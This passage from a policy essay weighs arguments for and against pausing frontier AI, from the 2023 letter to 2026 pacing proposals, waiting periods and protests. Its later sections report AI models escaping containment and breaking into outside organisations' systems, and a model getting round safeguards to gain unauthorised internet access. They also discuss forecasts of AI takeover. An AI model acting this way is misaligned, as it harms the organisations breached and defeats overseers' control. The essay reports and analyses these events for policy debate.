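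The two sides disagree about the knowledge condition, which is how much evidence of danger is needed to justify precaution. Neither can settle whether the warnings of many leading researchers are enough for a halt without considering the losses a halt would cause, which Bostrom tries to estimate.

### Did the letter fear the wrong harms?

Other critics think AI already does serious harm and that the letter focused on the wrong problems. The letter's first citation is a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots". Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, objected to the letter in a joint statement.

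Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, also criticised the letter separately. Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* quotes her as agreeing that the laboratories are in an out-of-control race but denying that anyone has developed a "digital mind" or is about to. She worries about the concentration of power, the reproduction of oppression, and damage to the information people rely on and to the natural environment. In the same article, the philosopher Émile Torres complains that the letter ignores harm companies have already done, citing the poverty-level wages of Kenyan contractors who reviewed graphic content for ChatGPT.

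The Future of Life Institute replied that present and future harms are "not mutually exclusive" challenges, and pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act and for arms control on autonomous weapons. Price makes much the same reply to *Nature*, adding that any serious regulator will have to deal with both kinds of risk.

This answers the charge that the institute doesn't care about present harms, but Bender and Torres have a better argument about the remedy. By the institute's own account, the pause would leave existing systems on the market. It would not help the Kenyan contractors or fix a biased model that a company already uses. Someone who mainly fears such harms should want labour law, audits and liability, and has little reason to put political effort into a training pause. Vredenburgh describes a third case, in which widespread use of AI gradually weakens institutions until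 a shock brings them down, as happened to banks before the financial crisis. Limiting new training runs would not remove that danger either, and she recommends monitoring how well social systems would withstand shocks.

Bender's point about minds is a weaker objection. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that the danger doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious, because it comes from systems that are very good at achieving outcomes. Critics can dispute his forecast, but they need to show that such systems won't exist or won't be dangerous, not only that a language model has no inner life.

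The two sides disagree over the damage condition. If extinction is a realistic threat, it meets that condition however bad the present harms are, and most of those harms, unlike extinction, leave people able to respond. The letter's remedy loses most of its justification if extinction isn't a realistic threat.

### Could a pause make things worse?

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Several are serious enough that even someone who accepts the danger might oppose stopping now.

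A pause could lead to a sudden jump in capability when it ends. If only large training runs stop, companies can keep improving chips and training methods, then use all the improvements at once. If training methods kept improving at the threefold yearly rate that MIRI's researchers cite, reaching a given capability after a five-year halt would take 1/243 of the computation it took before. Society would have had no time to adapt to the systems in between. Restricting research into training methods as well, as MIRI proposes, would address this problem but make the halt far more intrusive.

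A pause could also come at the wrong time. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after a dangerous system exists, when researchers can test the system itself and use it in their work. In his model, the best plan is often to reach that point quickly, then wait months or a few years before full deployment. A halt at the level of GPT-4 would use up that time while researchers had only weaker systems to study. If nothing bad happened, people might also conclude that the pause had been pointless and refuse a later one.

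Bostrom's argument for a late pause is good if people can recognise the right moment and stop there. Yudkowsky denies both, since he thinks a laboratory could cross the threshold without noticing and that the system might escape before anyone deployed it. The plan has another weakness, which Bostrom partly concedes. A developer can pause alone only while it is ahead, and he puts the current lead at a few months, so the pause may be shortest when it would be most useful.

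The most familiar objection to a pause is that less careful rivals would use it to catch up. The Future of Life Institute replied in 2023 that six months was too short for other countries to do so, and that nobody "wins" by building a system they can't control. The first point doesn't defend a halt lasting years. The second assumes that rivals see the danger and would stop because of it.

Economic models differ on whether the risk of catastrophe would deter an AI race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that even the risk of an enormous catastrophe doesn't. The disaster would hit every competitor equally, so it appears in all their payoffs and cancels out when they decide how soon to deploy. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), by contrast, a country that is well ahead and sufficiently afraid of catastrophe chooses to pause. If both countries fear being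 overtaken more than they fear catastrophe, they race.

The cancellation makes sense if the rival is going to build anyway, because a country that holds back then faces the same danger and gives up the benefits. It is much less plausible if holding back makes the rival hold back too. PauseAI's answer relies on this second case, since it calls for a worldwide treaty, with inspectors and chip tracking, so that no country has to trust another's promise. The treaty would deal with careless rivals if governments could agree to it and detect cheating, but it gives no country a reason to stop alone.

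Tight worldwide enforcement also makes another of Bostrom's fears more serious, that a temporary pause becomes permanent. A company's voluntary pause ends when a competitor catches up, whereas a tightly enforced worldwide ban leaves nowhere for development to resume. Pauses sometimes outlast their original purpose. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on its oldest nuclear reactors and later abandoned nuclear power altogether. But scientists' voluntary moratorium on recombinant DNA ended within about a year. Bostrom compares the problem to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water, because whenever the launch date arrives, the people in charge may prefer to wait a little longer.

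A clear exit condition would help, but a demand for proof of safety makes an open-ended halt likely. Whether that is bad depends on how large the risk is. For Yudkowsky, a permanent halt is much better than the likely alternative, but for someone who puts the risk at 5 percent, it could be a terrible mistake. For that person, the case for a pause depends on whether governments can design one they can end.

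### Could enforcement itself cause a catastrophe?

A worldwide halt needs some way of dealing with a country that refuses. Yudkowsky's willingness to bomb data centres, even at some risk of nuclear war, drew the angriest criticism of his essay. Some critics said he was calling for violence, and others that he wanted nuclear strikes on countries that wouldn't sign. A more careful objection is that a precaution against one catastrophe shouldn't create a serious chance of another. Bostrom notes that a treaty could start conflicts over accusations of cheating, and that enforcing it could push the world towards totalitarianism. The danger of totalitarianism would grow as training became cheaper, because inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller computers.

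Yudkowsky answered his critics twice, in notes that now accompany the TIME essay. On 30 March 2023 he argued that every law rests on force, since people who defy it go to jail, and that an honest advocate should admit this. He distinguished lawful force from the unlawful kind people usually mean by "violence", and said that calling his proposal violence might encourage actual terrorism. He accepted that critics could reasonably argue that his proposed treaty didn't justify the force needed to enforce it.

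The distinction works well for a country that signs a treaty and then breaks it. It is weaker for a country that never signed, and Yudkowsky conceded the next day that threatening to strike a non-signatory would be "extraordinary". His precedent was Israel's 1981 attack on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor. Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the example is little help in judging a strike on a nuclear-armed country, the case that worries people most.

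In the note of 31 March, he also denied having proposed the use of nuclear weapons. He supports the taboo against using them first. He meant that the allies should be prepared to destroy a dangerous data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. He said they should announce this well in advance, because countries can end up at war when they misjudge what others will fight over. He didn't expect governments to adopt the plan.

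A clear threat could make a strike less likely if the other side believed it. But Yudkowsky says the allies should make the threat clear even if they are wrong about the danger from the data centre. In that case they would risk nuclear war to prevent a disaster that was never going to happen. The plan therefore needs much better evidence than a pause does, because a mistaken strike could kill millions of people, while a mistaken pause wastes time and benefits.

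Whether a strike seems justified also depends on whether we count future generations. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a strike would lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point but carry a 10 percent chance of a nuclear war that killed a billion people. If we count only the eight billion people alive today, the strike would on average save 80 million lives and cause 100 million deaths. If we also count everyone who might live later, it could look well worth the risk, as long as humanity would recover from the war. Counting future generations is the best answer to Bostrom's case for speed, but it also makes dangerous enforcement easier to justify. Supporters of a pause who rely on it need a separate limit on the force they would accept.

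## What happened after the calls?

No leading laboratory announced a pause in response to the letter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he was correcting a claim in an early draft of the letter, not agreeing to its demand. Elon Musk, the letter's best-known signatory, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. Laboratory heads were still willing to endorse the worry. In May 2023 Altman, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement, which TIME printed in full. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but did not call for a pause or halt in development.

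PauseAI's protests grew slowly over the same period, while the companies kept training larger models. A handful of people demonstrated in Brussels in May 2023. A year later the group coordinated protests in about a dozen countries, and in June 2025 several dozen people gathered outside Google DeepMind's office in London.

### The turn inside the companies

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first laboratory to ask for a way to pause. On 4 June 2026, its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads its research institute, wrote that it "would be good for the world to have the option" of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI (Quartz, 2026). They worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. Claude was already writing more than 80 percent of Anthropic's code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma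 as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

Clark and Favaro said a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to take part, with a credible way to show that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think this was "a genuine call to slow down" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). His suspicion is reasonable, since a company can support a pause on these terms without having to slow down as long as its rivals refuse.

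In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped containment and broken into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, Anthropic then searched its records and found that several Claude models had got into the systems of three outside organisations. The damage seems to have been limited in both cases.

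OpenAI halted parts of its training for two weeks. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, reported in mid-August that some of the company's largest runs were still on hold while it added monitoring and tighter controls. In September OpenAI again delayed training its most powerful models, after an internal model got round its safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). These halts came closer to the letter's request than anything a laboratory announced in 2023. But OpenAI stopped alone and after something had gone wrong, whereas a precautionary pause is supposed to come before the harm.

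On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures by the next day. The signatories asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and said "they don't want a pause", as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

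The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, but most employees did not sign. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count from the first evening, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn. By that count, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's.

The statement is based on option value. Building the means to slow down is a small burden compared with slowing down, and it preserves a choice that competition would otherwise remove. People can therefore sign it even if they doubt a slowdown will ever be necessary. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, signed while saying he didn't know whether or when one would be needed.

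Nate Soares of MIRI found the statement too soft. He said experts disagree about whether AI has a 2 to 20 percent chance of destroying civilisation or one above 90 percent, and that officials would close a bridge immediately if engineers disagreed about it in the same way. Yudkowsky made the same comparison in TIME. It points to a real gap in the statement, because an option is useful only if people use it in time, and the signatories named no level of danger at which anyone should use it.

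### Amodei's two essays

Amodei (2026) went further in September, saying in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow down now. His first reason was that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next ones. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, later found a similar speed-up at Anthropic, which it estimated was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Amodei's second reason was the July incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of AI agents, no better aligned than OpenAI's, could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

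That would be a disaster, but people could recover and learn from it. His case for acting now therefore relies less on irreversibility than Yudkowsky's does, although he expects the possible damage to keep growing after that.

Amodei proposed three steps:

- Companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that someone can check whether they keep their promises. Anthropic committed to this at once.
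- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, China above all, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. The idea "made little sense back then", he wrote, because nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 could barely act in the world or deceive anyone, so he compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called current models a "gold mine" for researchers and wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In terms of the formula p × q × L > c, Amodei thinks q, the chance that a pause reveals the danger, was close to zero in 2023 and is now high.

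This is a good argument about laboratory research but a weaker one about institutions. The letter also asked for shared protocols, outside audits and new regulators, and governments could have started on those without a dangerous model to study. In July 2026 Amodei himself signed a statement that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" for pacing. Some of those tools might have existed by then if work had begun three years earlier.

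On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), and announced restrictions on his own company. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), the company will use the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. More than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work. No incident prompted the delay, so it is more precautionary than OpenAI's halts.

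Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors don't seem to have been alarmed, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). However, one day's price change is weak evidence about what the delay will cost.

Anthropic also adopted a waiting period: for 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving later ones. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait, for 60 to 90 days at first, and to let an agency extend the period. The wait is meant to keep AI systems from improving their successors faster than people can follow.

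He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. But they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that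 broke the rules, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. If he is right, a company could comply with a limit based on perplexity while its systems became more dangerous.

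### How pacing differs from the 2023 calls

The letter's signatories and PauseAI both put the burden of proof on the builders before training starts. Under Amodei's proposed law, companies would have to produce much of the evidence by assessing the risks of each new frontier model and submitting it to outside testing. But the government could block a model only if it found an "unacceptable risk", so training would normally go ahead if the evidence were unclear.

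Amodei's fifth principle is stricter and would block models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". OpenAI's proposal has the same structure, and here both companies come close to the letter's rule that confidence must grow with the stakes. Neither proposal has settled where the thresholds are. How close the companies come depends on this, because a threshold that no planned model will reach for years puts no burden on anyone today.

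The conditions for ending a pause differ even more. A 60-day wait ends on schedule unless the agency extends it, even if researchers have learned nothing. Anthropic's own delay ends when Anthropic is satisfied. PauseAI would continue its halt until someone could guarantee safety, and the letter called for outside experts to oversee the safety protocols. Pacing largely avoids the danger that a temporary halt becomes permanent, because development resumes by default, but people who think the next few models could be catastrophic would consider that default its main defect.

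### How much time would a waiting period buy?

The day after Amodei's essay, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose judgments Gan used, estimated the effect of these measures. Its response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), supports waiting periods but finds the proposed ones too short. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's latest model to estimate when superintelligence would arrive.

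| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60–90 in the middle columns) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |
| Source | Lifland | Lifland | Gould and Bostock |

The delay to superintelligence is longer than the wait because the rule applies to each new model in turn, but only a little longer, because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one they are waiting for. The 126 days come to about a third of a year, while Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining has an even smaller effect. Lifland estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days, since the company's other research continues,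 though he thinks the model behind this estimate slightly underestimates the effect.

Both sets of figures come from the same group's model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland also warns that his figures are medians of very wide distributions, and they assume that the companies keep following the rule throughout the period of rapid progress. But the reason for the small effect is easy to check without the model. If a laboratory's newest system is only a little better than its last one, waiting two months to use it sets the laboratory back only slightly.

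The AI Futures Project wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible. It thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so the United States can't do this alone. A pause would provide some time and show China that the United States was serious about a deal. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

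Unlike the 2023 letter, this proposal includes a plan for what to do if a rival refuses. Its weak point is that China's leaders might see an American pause either as evidence of sincerity or as a chance to catch up while the talks dragged on. The United States would lose part of its lead before it knew how they had interpreted the pause.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano also called in November for a pause until alignment and security were in a much better state. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. On that forecast, a four-month delay would be useful but not change much unless people used it to agree on a longer one.

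Mowshowitz supports pacing and most of Amodei's proposals, but complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts without argument that good choices can make the risk "very small". Whether they can is the main disagreement between Amodei and those who want a pause. A few more months of careful engineering are very valuable if such engineering is enough, but they mostly postpone the problem if nobody knows how to align a superintelligence.

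The most prominent critic on the other side is David Sacks, an investor and President Trump's former AI "czar". In August, before either essay appeared, he accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", that is, of using fear of AI to obtain rules that only Anthropic could easily meet. He said that a regulator would leave models waiting in long queues for approval and handicap the United States against China. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the frontier companies and favour smaller ones, such as exemptions for companies below a certain revenue.

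The waiting period fits Amodei's reply fairly well. It applies to models with significantly greater capabilities, so it restricts the leading developers most, including Anthropic. Sacks's point about China is harder to answer. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If China didn't adopt the rule, a delay of 126 days could use up between a third and two thirds of that lead. This is why Amodei's plan also includes export controls and talks with China.

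### Governments and protesters

The American government has mostly asked for voluntary measures. On 29 September, several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Hiring auditors doesn't slow AI development, though auditors could help verify a slowdown.

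A draft bill in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, comes closer to the 2023 demands because it would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the bill has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If Christiano's forecast is right, those measures would start too late.

Protest has also spread beyond the groups that began it. On 20 October, activists in 50 American cities and college campuses held a walkout to demand a freeze on AI development. The organiser was Irreplaceable, a non-profit that climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade unionists had launched in August. About two dozen people came to OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, some with signs that read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data ...", according to KQED's *'Freeze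 AI Now:' Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). PauseAI marched in London in November.

Data centres have drawn opposition from many people who may not care about human extinction. On 18 July, 142 protests against data centres took place across 42 US states, mostly over electricity bills, noise, pollution and water. New York's governor has since imposed a one-year moratorium on large new data centres. The moratorium could slow AI development a little, but it isn't a precaution against losing control of AI, and better power lines might satisfy many of its supporters.

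In a survey published in June, 63 percent of Americans thought that AI was advancing too quickly, according to the Center for AI Safety. These people may not all support a halt. Amodei, for example, also thinks that AI is advancing too quickly but opposes a halt.

### Did the 2023 calls cause any of this?

The people who changed course in 2026 mostly cite developments from that year. Amodei cites faster progress and the July incident, and he mentions the 2023 letter only to say that its timing was wrong. Altman said the Hugging Face breach was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, endorsed the employees' statement a week after it appeared, citing the escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *STATEMENT*, 2026). Mowshowitz writes that he would have opposed forcing the laboratories to slow down before the breach,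 but that afterwards it looked as if OpenAI might need to halt.

The breach can't explain everything, because Anthropic asked for a pause mechanism seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed it. But Anthropic's stated reason, that Claude was doing more and more of the work of building its successors, was also recent. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) adds another cause for the September agreement among Amodei, Altman and Musk, the earlier resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned publicly about the threat to humanity.

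The evidence linking Anthropic's June proposal to the 2023 letter is mostly their resemblance. The letter asked for a public and verifiable pause that included every key developer, and the proposal has the same features. But anyone who thought seriously about rival companies stopping together would probably arrive at those features, so the resemblance doesn't show that one came from the other.

The wording of the employees' statement is better evidence that the earlier calls had influence, although not the kind campaigners wanted. Mowshowitz thinks the statement gained support partly because it referred to pacing and avoided older terms such as "pause" and "shutdown". Its drafters seem to have wanted to distance it from the earlier calls. Altman has said that OpenAI helped to shape the wording.

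Altman and Amodei had accepted in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction, and their companies kept building it for three years. Another warning of the same kind therefore probably did not change their minds. The campaigns may still have made a slowdown easier to propose once the companies had their own reasons for wanting one, but nobody can test that from the order of events.
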